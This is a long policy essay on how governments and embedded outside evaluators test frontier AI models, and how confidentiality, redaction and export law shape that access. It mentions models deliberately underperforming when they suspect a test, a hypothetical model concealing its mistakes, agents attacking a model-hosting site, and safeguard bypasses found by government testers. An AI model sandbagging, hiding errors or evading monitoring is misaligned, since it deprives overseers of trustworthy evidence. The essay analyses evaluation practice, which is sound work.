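American law can treat showing technology to a foreigner as an export, even if nothing leaves the country. If a company in California shows controlled source code to a French engineer, the law treats this as an export to France. Letting a foreigner look at equipment can also count as an export if doing so reveals controlled technology. BIS's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)* allows many encryption exports without a licence but does not authorise companies to release source code to nationals of certain embargoed countries.

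An inspector's visit could therefore also count as an export. BIS has standing exemptions for certain goods and technology for official OPCW and IAEA inspections. A foreign evaluator testing an American AI model has no comparable treaty to rely on.

How much export controls affect a test depends on the tester's access. Giving a British tester a copy of controlled weights would clearly be an export. Discussing how the company trained the model might also be one if it revealed controlled technology. If the tester only sends questions to the model over the internet, the same legal argument arises as after the Anthropic order. Most such tests need no licence while the model is not on a control list, but Commerce can require one by letter.

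Lutnick's exemption suggests that the government could let foreign evaluators in by approving an organisation and extending that approval to its foreign staff. But it could then exclude an evaluator whose findings it expected to dislike, and the reasons might never become public.

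## Government testing of frontier AI models

Export law may determine whether a foreign tester can access an American AI model at all. Once testers have access, what they learn and what the developer reveals depend on the type of access.

Governments test frontier models mainly to find out whether they could help someone break into computers or make a biological weapon. A developer may not know everything its model can do, so it has more reason to welcome an expert than a chemical company has to welcome an inspector. The inspector wants to find out what the company has been doing, which the company already knows.

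In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has usually done the testing. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have let government testers try models before release, according to the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has similar voluntary arrangements.

### What each kind of access reveals

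| Access | What a tester can learn | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What a customer can get the model to do | Little that customers cannot already see |
| Version without safeguards | What the model can do when it does not refuse | Abilities the company keeps from customers |
| Visible reasoning | How the model reached an answer, and whether it suspected a test | Text a rival could use to train its own model |
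| Fine-tuning, or further training | What the model could do after someone retrained it | How the model responds to training |
| Weights | How the model works internally | The model itself |
| Internal documents | How the company trained, tested and protected the model | Methods, plans and known weaknesses |

Suppose a tester sets a model 100 hacking tasks through the public interface. It completes 5, fails 15 and refuses 80. The model might be able to complete anywhere from 5 to 85 of the tasks, because the tester can't tell how it would have done on the ones it refused. If a version without safeguards completes 60, the tester knows that only the safeguards prevent a customer from using the model to complete the other 55, and can then try to bypass them.

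Even a model's public interface can reveal information its developer meant to keep secret. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues copied the final layer of two older OpenAI models with less than $20 worth of ordinary queries. That layer was a very small part of each model.

Government testers have already had access to more than the public interface. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic describes giving them model versions with full, partial and no safeguards, along with documents on how the safeguards worked and where they had failed. The testers found a way around the safeguards that was serious enough for Anthropic to redesign part of the system.

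OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes a similar case. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Combined with another technique, the flaws let an attacker take control about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Both accounts come from the companies, which chose what to publish, but they show that developers can benefit from giving government testers access.

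A model's reasoning, the text it writes while working towards an answer, can show testers whether it solved a problem or guessed. It may also show that the model suspected it was being tested and deliberately underperformed. Developers guard this text because a rival can train its own model on it, a practice called distillation. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it hid the raw reasoning from customers, citing competitive advantage as one reason. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that by October 2026, members of Congress from both parties wanted federal guidance on stopping foreign companies from copying American models this way.

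Fine-tuning can uncover abilities that a model does not show when questioned. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor et al., 2025), a team led by the UK institute had one group train models to underperform on purpose and another try to identify them. The second group could not do so reliably, but training the underperforming models on a single correct example consistently brought out their full ability. The same training sometimes improved models that had not been trained to underperform, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose.

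Fine-tuning also shows what a thief could do with a stolen model. OpenAI researchers trained gpt-oss, whose weights the company planned to publish, to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that it still did worse than OpenAI's o3 model. A tester who does this to a stronger model creates a version that needs at least as much protection as the original.

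Testers can do nearly all of this on the developer's servers, without holding the weights, but the developer can then record their questions. If officials asked repeatedly about one type of power-station controller, the company, or anyone who hacked it, might work out which weakness they were worried about. A government that runs the model on its own machines keeps its questions private, but it then has to protect the weights.

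Internal documents contain information that no test of the model can reveal. They may show whether the company sells the same version it submitted for testing, or whether its staff found a danger and left it out of the public report. They also contain much of what a competitor would most like to know, such as how the company prepared its training data.

How convincing a test is depends on more than the kind of access the auditor gets. An auditor who has the weights for two days may learn less than one who uses a limited interface for six months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, therefore proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from a time-limited assessment of one system to continuous checking that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. A company could publish its level without the evidence, which would give outsiders some idea of how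 far to trust the result, though they would still have to trust whoever awarded the level.

### What outsiders can check without access

Developers publish a lot about their models' safety. *From Claim to Check*, a 2026 paper by Chaudhury, examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers and found that 21 percent, or about 13 claims, could be verified using only the information released with them.

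The main problems in checking companies' claims were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the method, and lack of access to the materials companies had used in their evaluations. If a company announces that its model refuses 98 percent of dangerous requests, a reader would need to know which requests the company used, how many times it tried each one, and whether it counted vague answers as refusals. Companies could make some of these claims easier to check without revealing secrets. In this example, the company might have a good reason to withhold the requests, but it could still explain how it counted refusals.

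The 21 percent figure is a rough guide. Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept and designed the scoring system for it, and 61 claims are a small sample. A claim that outsiders can't verify may still be true.

Outsiders can test a model much more thoroughly when its developer publishes the weights. The AI Security Institute compared the hacking abilities of leading open and closed models and found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. A closed model's lead in hacking may therefore be worth protecting for less than a year, though the methods behind it could stay valuable for longer.

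### The American framework

President Trump set up the current American system on 2 June 2026 with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order directs officials to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The order doesn't mention tests for biological weapons.

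Under the order, a developer can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to share it with other "trusted partners". The government helps choose these partners, which may get the model before the public does. According to Lawfare, an earlier draft allowed 90 days, and the order put testing under the security agencies instead of the civilian standards office that had been doing it.

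The order requires "appropriate" terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and insider risk, but it gives companies no enforceable rights against the government. Companies get much weaker protection than under the chemical weapons law, which lets an American company claim compensation if an inspector leaks its secrets.

A developer might still have a claim under the Constitution. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court ruled that trade secrets are property and that the government could owe compensation if it disclosed data it had explicitly promised to keep confidential. A developer's claim may therefore depend on what the government promised, but the framework containing the detailed terms is secret.

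Most of what the public knows about those terms comes from press reports, which Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) summarises for a court. The framework reportedly covers closed models whose advanced capabilities could threaten national security, but does not clearly define either part of that test. During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the company's employees would have only restricted access to it. Officials from several parts of the administration would review the model.

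Restricting employees' access to the model during the review would reduce the risk of a leak and might keep the government's questions from the company. However, the developer might be unable to use its best model in its own research for a month, while competitors kept using theirs.

The White House plan for vetting AI models exempts open models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, report that the exemption emerged after officials met large technology companies at the White House in August. The exemption makes some sense, because giving the government access before release offers less protection when anyone will soon be able to download the model. But it also means the government may not see a dangerous open model until it is too late to recall it.

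The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June supports that view. According to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026), by July officials were also deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

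### The withheld documents

The order classified only the tests. There is a good case for keeping them secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass, and the questions might reveal weaknesses in government computers. The case for hiding the rest of the framework is weaker, but a White House official told Axios in August that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

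Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. It sued four government bodies on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Two weeks later the government released 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out. Marcus found little in them beyond the names of two officials involved (2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

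The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of 30 October, it withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives the reasons for each group:

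| Records | Reasons for withholding them |
|---|---|
| The framework, seven pages | National security, a cybersecurity law, internal deliberations and legal advice |
| A draft of the executive order, seven pages | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, 46 pages | National security, the cybersecurity law, confidential commercial information |

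The government claimed commercial confidentiality only for the messages, because it had drawn up the partner lists from companies' confidential customer lists. It did not claim that the framework contained company secrets, so publishing the framework would probably not harm the developers, even if the government has other reasons to withhold it. The national security claim is also hard to reconcile with the August remark, because that exemption covers only classified information. The government may have classified some or all of the framework, and no court is known to have ruled on its reasons for withholding it.

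More than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to the White House in September asking it to publish the framework. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that they argued secrecy favours the largest developers. Officials had shown the framework to selected companies but generally left out smaller and open-source ones. A company that has read the rules can build the 30 days into its release schedule and prepare the secure facilities, while a newcomer may learn of the rules shortly before a launch.

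This probably affects few developers today, since open models are exempt and only a handful of companies can build a closed model powerful enough to qualify. The argument is stronger for those companies' customers. A small cybersecurity firm might want early access to a new model to protect its clients, but it can't find out how to become a trusted partner or which of its competitors already are.

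### American tests before British ones

In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official told Politico that this was "because they're American companies" and that it had been the policy for every new frontier model. The aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

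Trade secrets aside, Washington might worry about letting even a close ally be the first to run a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software. That government could repair its own computers before anyone else learns of the flaws, but it could also use the flaws to attack others.

The request affected some models more than others. Anthropic did not give the British institute Mythos 5.1, which was available only to certain American organisations. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, OpenAI and Anthropic had also both launched new models on 22 September. British testers can use a model once it is on public sale, but by then it is too late to fix a problem before release, and they may still lack a version without safeguards.

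The administration reversed the request within weeks. The Telegraph reported the reversal on 11 October, and the Straits Times carried a Reuters summary, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). In *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, Stan (2026) reports that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute would keep its access to models before release. But that access still depends on the companies' goodwill and the American government's consent.

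### What the law can demand

The European Union has gone furthest in giving officials a right of access. Article 91 of its AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models. If the documents are not enough, or if officials suspect a serious risk across the EU, Article 92 lets them test the model themselves or appoint independent experts to test it. They can ask for access through the model's interface or other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

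These powers took effect on 2 August 2026 under the act's timetable. Before then, the Commission had to negotiate for access. On 1 June it confirmed that it had reached an agreement with Anthropic on access to the company's Mythos model, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code, to ask only for data that is strictly necessary, and to delete it when they no longer need it. These duties closely resemble the OPCW's and leave the same question open: how much must a tester see to judge whether a model is dangerous?

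The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they are following the AI Act. Developers that sign the safety chapter send the Commission a full report on each of their most powerful models, but when they need to publish something, they can release a summary that leaves out sensitive commercial information.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety rules and report serious incidents to state officials, but it does not give the state power to test models. Developers can redact what they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

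Suppose a company discovers that one set of scientific papers taught its model to help with dangerous viruses. In a document published under SB 53, it could redact the details of the papers and cite public safety as the reason. The company would not need the state's approval first, though the attorney general could sue later if it broke the law. Under the AI Act, the European Commission could demand the details and keep them confidential. The European approach makes it easier to detect a false excuse, but it also means that one more organization holds the secret.

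The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, would not require evaluators to be licensed. More people could then do the work, but the government would have no licensing process to check an evaluator's security before a developer shared its secrets. Officials could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which would probably require evidence from detailed tests. The bill would also override some state laws, and Anthropic said it would rewrite that part because the wording was too imprecise.

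The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand documents under existing law. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly asked about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and later that month demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Existing law also bars the FTC from publishing trade secrets and exempts subpoenaed files from freedom of information requests, although Congress can still obtain them.

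An investigation like this is poorly suited to finding out whether a model could help make a weapon, but better suited to checking the kind of public claims that Chaudhury examined. If a company advertised that its model refused 98 percent of dangerous requests, investigators could compare the claim with the company's internal results. But customers might already have relied on the claim by then.

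### Testers as targets for thieves

Developers' strongest argument for limiting access is that spies can try to steal a model's weights from any organisation that has a copy, and a small testing office may be easier to break into than the developer. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo and colleagues, identified 38 ways to steal weights, including bribing employees and breaking into buildings.

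Each additional copy of a model's weights adds to the risk of theft. Suppose, for example, that a thief has a 2 percent chance each year of stealing the weights from the developer. If three testers also hold copies and each is equally secure, the chance of at least one theft each year rises to almost 8 percent. If the testers are less secure than the developer, the chance is higher still.

Intelligence agencies can also lose secrets, including the NSA, which now determines whether a model is powerful enough for the American framework. In 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. The following year, criminals used one of them in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, then compared the loss to the theft of Tomahawk missiles.

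The argument against handing over the weights is therefore strong, but it does not justify refusing other kinds of access. Testers can work on the developer's servers without creating another copy of the weights. Someone who stole their passwords could still query a version of the model without safeguards, which would be dangerous. The company could end that access by shutting off the account, but it could not take back stolen weights.

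Reasoning transcripts fall in between, because a tester who keeps thousands of them has material that a rival could use for training. A developer could let testers read the transcripts on its own computers and take away only scores and short extracts. The chemical company in the American trial inspection did something similar when it left a locked container of sensitive drawings on the site. But chemical inspectors could compare the drawings with the actual pipes, while AI testers would have to trust that the company was showing them everything the model had written.

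## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

A company can choose which transcripts to show a visiting tester, but it has more trouble hiding things from people who work in its offices and use its internal systems. These embedded evaluators get access by contract, since no law entitles them to it, and the company can ask for something in return, usually a say over what they publish.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence". But on 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies feared that embedded staff would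 take secrets to rivals.

Reuters' sources said the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at a competitor at the same time. Like the officials who accompany chemical inspectors around a plant, the employees could monitor what the evaluators examined, including which files they opened. But an engineer who thinks a safety test was rushed may not tell the evaluators in front of a colleague.

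The bar on simultaneous work is hard to apply because few organisations can do this kind of evaluation. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a bar could apply only to its individual employees. Two METR employees at different companies could still share what they learn, so the companies also depend on METR's own rules, which sort information into six levels of confidentiality. METR (2026) says that under the strictest rules, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

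Outsiders might also steal secrets from an evaluator. METR (2026) disclosed two near-misses in August. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense. In May, others tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. The incidents support having evaluators work on the developer's own equipment, an arrangement Anthropic and OpenAI now use.

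*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) includes both companies' responses to the Reuters story. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before decided for themselves what to publish. It kept a right to approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models worked.

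Anthropic's answer does not match the terms of at least one METR review. A week later, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's reports by then. Anthropic did neither, so its answer may fairly describe what it did, though not what the terms allowed it to do.

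### What the contracts allow

The two people told Reuters that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed, and a week later it announced new terms for METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic would instead show the information to evaluators, who would publish their conclusions and as much of the evidence as they could.

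Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with what the company calls "employee-like access". Anthropic cannot veto their reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

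OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, after OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research describes its terms in some detail in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), as does Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic.

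| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | How risky Anthropic's models are, including how much they speed up its research | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' safeguards | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks |
| Team and length | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks from early December |
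| Access | "Employee-like", including internal tools | Selected released and unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected internal tests |
| The company's power over the report | Can require redactions but has no veto | Can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redactions, and bars results about models it uses only internally |
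| What evaluators can tell readers about the limits | Whether important findings depended on redacted evidence | How redactions affected the conclusions | Which access OpenAI refused, and whether redactions affected the conclusions |

The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious restriction, because a developer's most capable model is often one it has not released. Transluce will study at least one internal model and give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but it can publish only those about released models.

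METR and Goodfire have different jobs at OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's plan for METR to look for misbehaviour in its largest run to date of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like ordinary contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

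Conversations with employees also pose a problem. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo Research that OpenAI switched off a monitoring system for a week. Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from the system's records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its own conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it may also keep a true account from the public if there is no written record of what happened.

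Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

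OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors could ask to speak to other employees. That is a reasonable defence of a pilot, but it doesn't justify calling the access employee-like. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

### Delay, payment and removal

OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. The principles for outside assessors that it set out in September include time to fix problems before anyone publishes them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Software companies commonly ask for the same thing. The request is sound because a report on how a model can evade monitoring could help someone exploit the gap if it came out before the repair.

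A delay with no end date, however, would work like a veto. The length should depend on how long the repair takes, and some repairs are quick. OpenAI, for example, needed no more than one business day to fix the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. If a finding leaves nothing to repair, such as an evaluator's conclusion that a company's safety argument is weak, delay protects only the company.

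Payment arrangements for outside evaluators vary. Transluce and its staff accept no money from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. METR receives access and tokens (units of model use) from companies including Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic is paying Faculty, Accenture's AI arm, which it named in September as its first embedded evaluator. In the same announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that evaluation should not be funded this way.

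An unpaid evaluator can still lose its access, because a company can decline to renew a short contract. Transluce intends to return to OpenAI in early 2027 with broader access, but the two have not settled the details. Transluce therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI while it writes its first report.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot covering several companies. METR has acknowledged that it offered participants a "silent exit option" partly because its work depends on good relations with them. Letting companies leave quietly may persuade more of them to join, but readers then cannot tell whether a company never took part or dropped out after seeing the results.

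### What a redaction takes away

Suppose a company has developed an unpublished training method that cuts its costs by a third. An embedded evaluator compares two versions of a model, one trained with the method and one without it, on 1,000 tasks where both make mistakes. The ordinary version hides its mistake in 20 tasks, and the new version hides it in 120. The evaluator suspects one step of the method, because a third version, trained without that step, hides its mistake in only 30.

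The company could redact only the description of the step and the figure for the savings. Readers would still learn that an unnamed change to training had raised concealment from 2 to 12 percent, and that leaving out part of the change had almost reversed the effect. They could judge whether the increase was worrying and whether the evaluator had run enough tests. If the evaluator had run only 50 tasks on each version, the same percentages would mean one hidden mistake against six, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in nine.

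Even this redaction left readers unable to tell whether other companies' models were likely to have the same problem, and a rival that used a similar step might never think to check. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that competitors learn about one another's safety work mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately is socially and legally difficult.

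The company might reply that the percentages also give too much away, since they reveal that it has changed its training. A broad redaction would remove both the percentages and the comparison, and might leave only a sentence expressing "moderate concern" that the model conceals mistakes. Readers couldn't tell whether concealment had risen from 2 to 12 percent or from 2 to 2.1 percent. They would have to trust the evaluator's judgement without the evidence they would need to decide whether the evaluator deserved that trust.

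A compromise is often possible. The evaluator could say that the step affects how the company rewards the model, without saying how. As with lifting part of a shroud at a chemical plant, the problem is that the company decides how much to reveal.

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree, their agreement lets Transluce appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but it is part of the foundation's board. The OPCW's Confidentiality Commission has little power, but its members belong to neither side's organisation. A regulator, or an expert both sides trusted to keep the secret, could read the disputed passage and decide whether the company needed to remove it.

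Otherwise, the evaluator's main recourse is to tell readers that something important is missing, which also requires judgement. In its pilot report, METR decided for itself which redactions were relevant enough to mention, and acknowledged that this was subjective. Companies had removed some interesting supporting details that the report did not explicitly flag.

### A finding with most of the evidence removed

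METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first major report under Anthropic's new terms, severely tested these rules. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the acceleration.

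METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers move faster. METR added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly where the gaps are, but they cannot check whether the missing evidence supports METR's conclusions. The gaps matter more because, according to METR, much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

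The public still learned something new from the evaluators' access. In August, Anthropic announced that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), an unpublished version of the announcement was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. Using one of the company's indicators, METR calculated that research had sped up by a factor of 1.97.

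The public statement was consistent with that figure, but "not yet" could imply that two was still some way off. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Without access to the private document, nobody outside Anthropic would have known how close the estimate was to two.

METR has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research.

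Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons business committee, requested the unredacted report on 27 November. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter on 4 December. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

Byrne (2026) wrote back the same day to ask for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that Anthropic's reason for not publishing the material did not justify withholding it from a committee. The argument is strong because Anthropic's stated worry was about other AI developers, and the committee does not train models. The company could still fear a leak, since more people would know the secret and Parliament has not signed METR's contract. Anthropic could reduce that risk by letting a few members read the report at its London office without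 taking a copy, though they might need technical help to interpret the evidence.

### Companies that choose their own auditors

The White House has made outside auditing a political commitment, but not a legal one. On 29 September 2026, it published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it, agreeing to monitor risks, set up internal controls, bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

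The accord contained no dates. The companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some in December, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports:

- By 31 December, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

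An auditor who starts on 31 December may have to wait a month for standards to audit against, which the company will write itself. The companies have also set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, argues in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord also does not define who may carry out an assessment, what makes an auditor independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review, while another admitted a sceptical team with wide access, and both could say they had kept the same promise. Schellman sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain from a rule requiring accreditation. But the gap is real, and OpenAI already presents its four pilots, which differ greatly in scope, as part of its commitments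 under the accord.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably fail the independence rules that apply to accountants, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR.

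Anthropic gave up its veto a month after Gyges wrote this, which answers part of the complaint but not the point about authority. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, and the supervisor's agency can punish the bank. If METR discovers something alarming, it can publish only what the contract allows, and then depends on the company, the public or a government to act.

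Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. This rule excludes the most obvious conflicts of interest but not friendships, and it is hard to reconcile with paying Faculty. Banning all social ties would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models, because they have worked with, or live near, the people who build them. The OPCW has the same difficulty when it recruits inspectors from chemical companies.

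METR's record is better evidence of its independence than its location. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, it criticised the company for relying on a small, poorly framed staff survey. In October, METR published weaknesses it had found in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents, so deep access can lead to published criticism. Neither example shows what METR would do with a finding that might make it lose all future access.

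Cotra proposes to deal with friendly auditors by making them publish their evidence and methods, so that other scientists can tell careful evaluators from lenient ones. This would be more useful than a list of approved firms, but it works least well where a company has redacted the most, as in METR's report on Anthropic's research speed.

### Rivals as testers

Competitors have the skills to test each other's models and do not depend on each other for access or money. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly discussed doing this, and they tried it once in 2025. According to VentureBeat, some of the tests used long simulated conversations to see how models behaved in difficult situations. Anthropic said such tests improve when organisations compare notes, because no single team can think of every useful scenario.

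The results did not consistently favour one company. Reasoning models generally resisted attempts to get around their safeguards, and OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than one of Anthropic's Claude models.

Rival companies have good reason to look hard for faults in each other's models, but they also stand to gain the most from stealing a training method. They would therefore make poor embedded evaluators, and are better suited to answering questions that only require querying a model from outside. Companies that expect to test each other again may also be tempted to go easy. Publishing the full test results would make leniency harder to hide, and would reveal less about training than an embedded evaluator's report might.

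## Checking AI systems without revealing their weights

An embedded evaluator learns a developer's secrets and promises to keep them. Some researchers want tests in which the evaluator never sees the secrets, so no promise is needed. A computer would hold both the model and the questions, run the test, and release only the kind of result that both sides had agreed to beforehand.

Suppose a biosecurity group has 300 unpublished questions about dangerous viruses, and a developer has a model it will not hand over. The test could work like this:

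1. The developer calculates a fingerprint of the model's weights and publishes it.
2. The two sides agree on the test software and on what may leave the computer, for example only "pass" or "fail".
3. The software starts in an environment that neither side can look into or alter, and each side checks that it is the software they approved.
4. The developer sends in the weights and the group sends in its questions, both encrypted.
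5. The software compares the weights with the published fingerprint, runs the test, releases the result and erases everything else.

Four methods can do this or part of it.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Whom or what to trust | Cost and readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Weights, questions, test software | The agreed result and a signed record of the software | The chip maker, and often the cloud provider | A few percent slower; tried on a small commercial model |
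| Zero-knowledge proofs | The developer's record of its own computation | The answer and a proof | The mathematics and the proof software | Minutes of work for a very small model; experimental |
| Repeated computation | Weights, recorded questions and answers, settings | Match or no match | The second computer and whoever guards it | Cheap if it covers only a sample; prototypes |
| Network taps | All traffic in and out of a data centre | Fingerprints of the traffic | Guards and inspectors at the site | Designs, with no full device yet |

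### Fingerprints of weights

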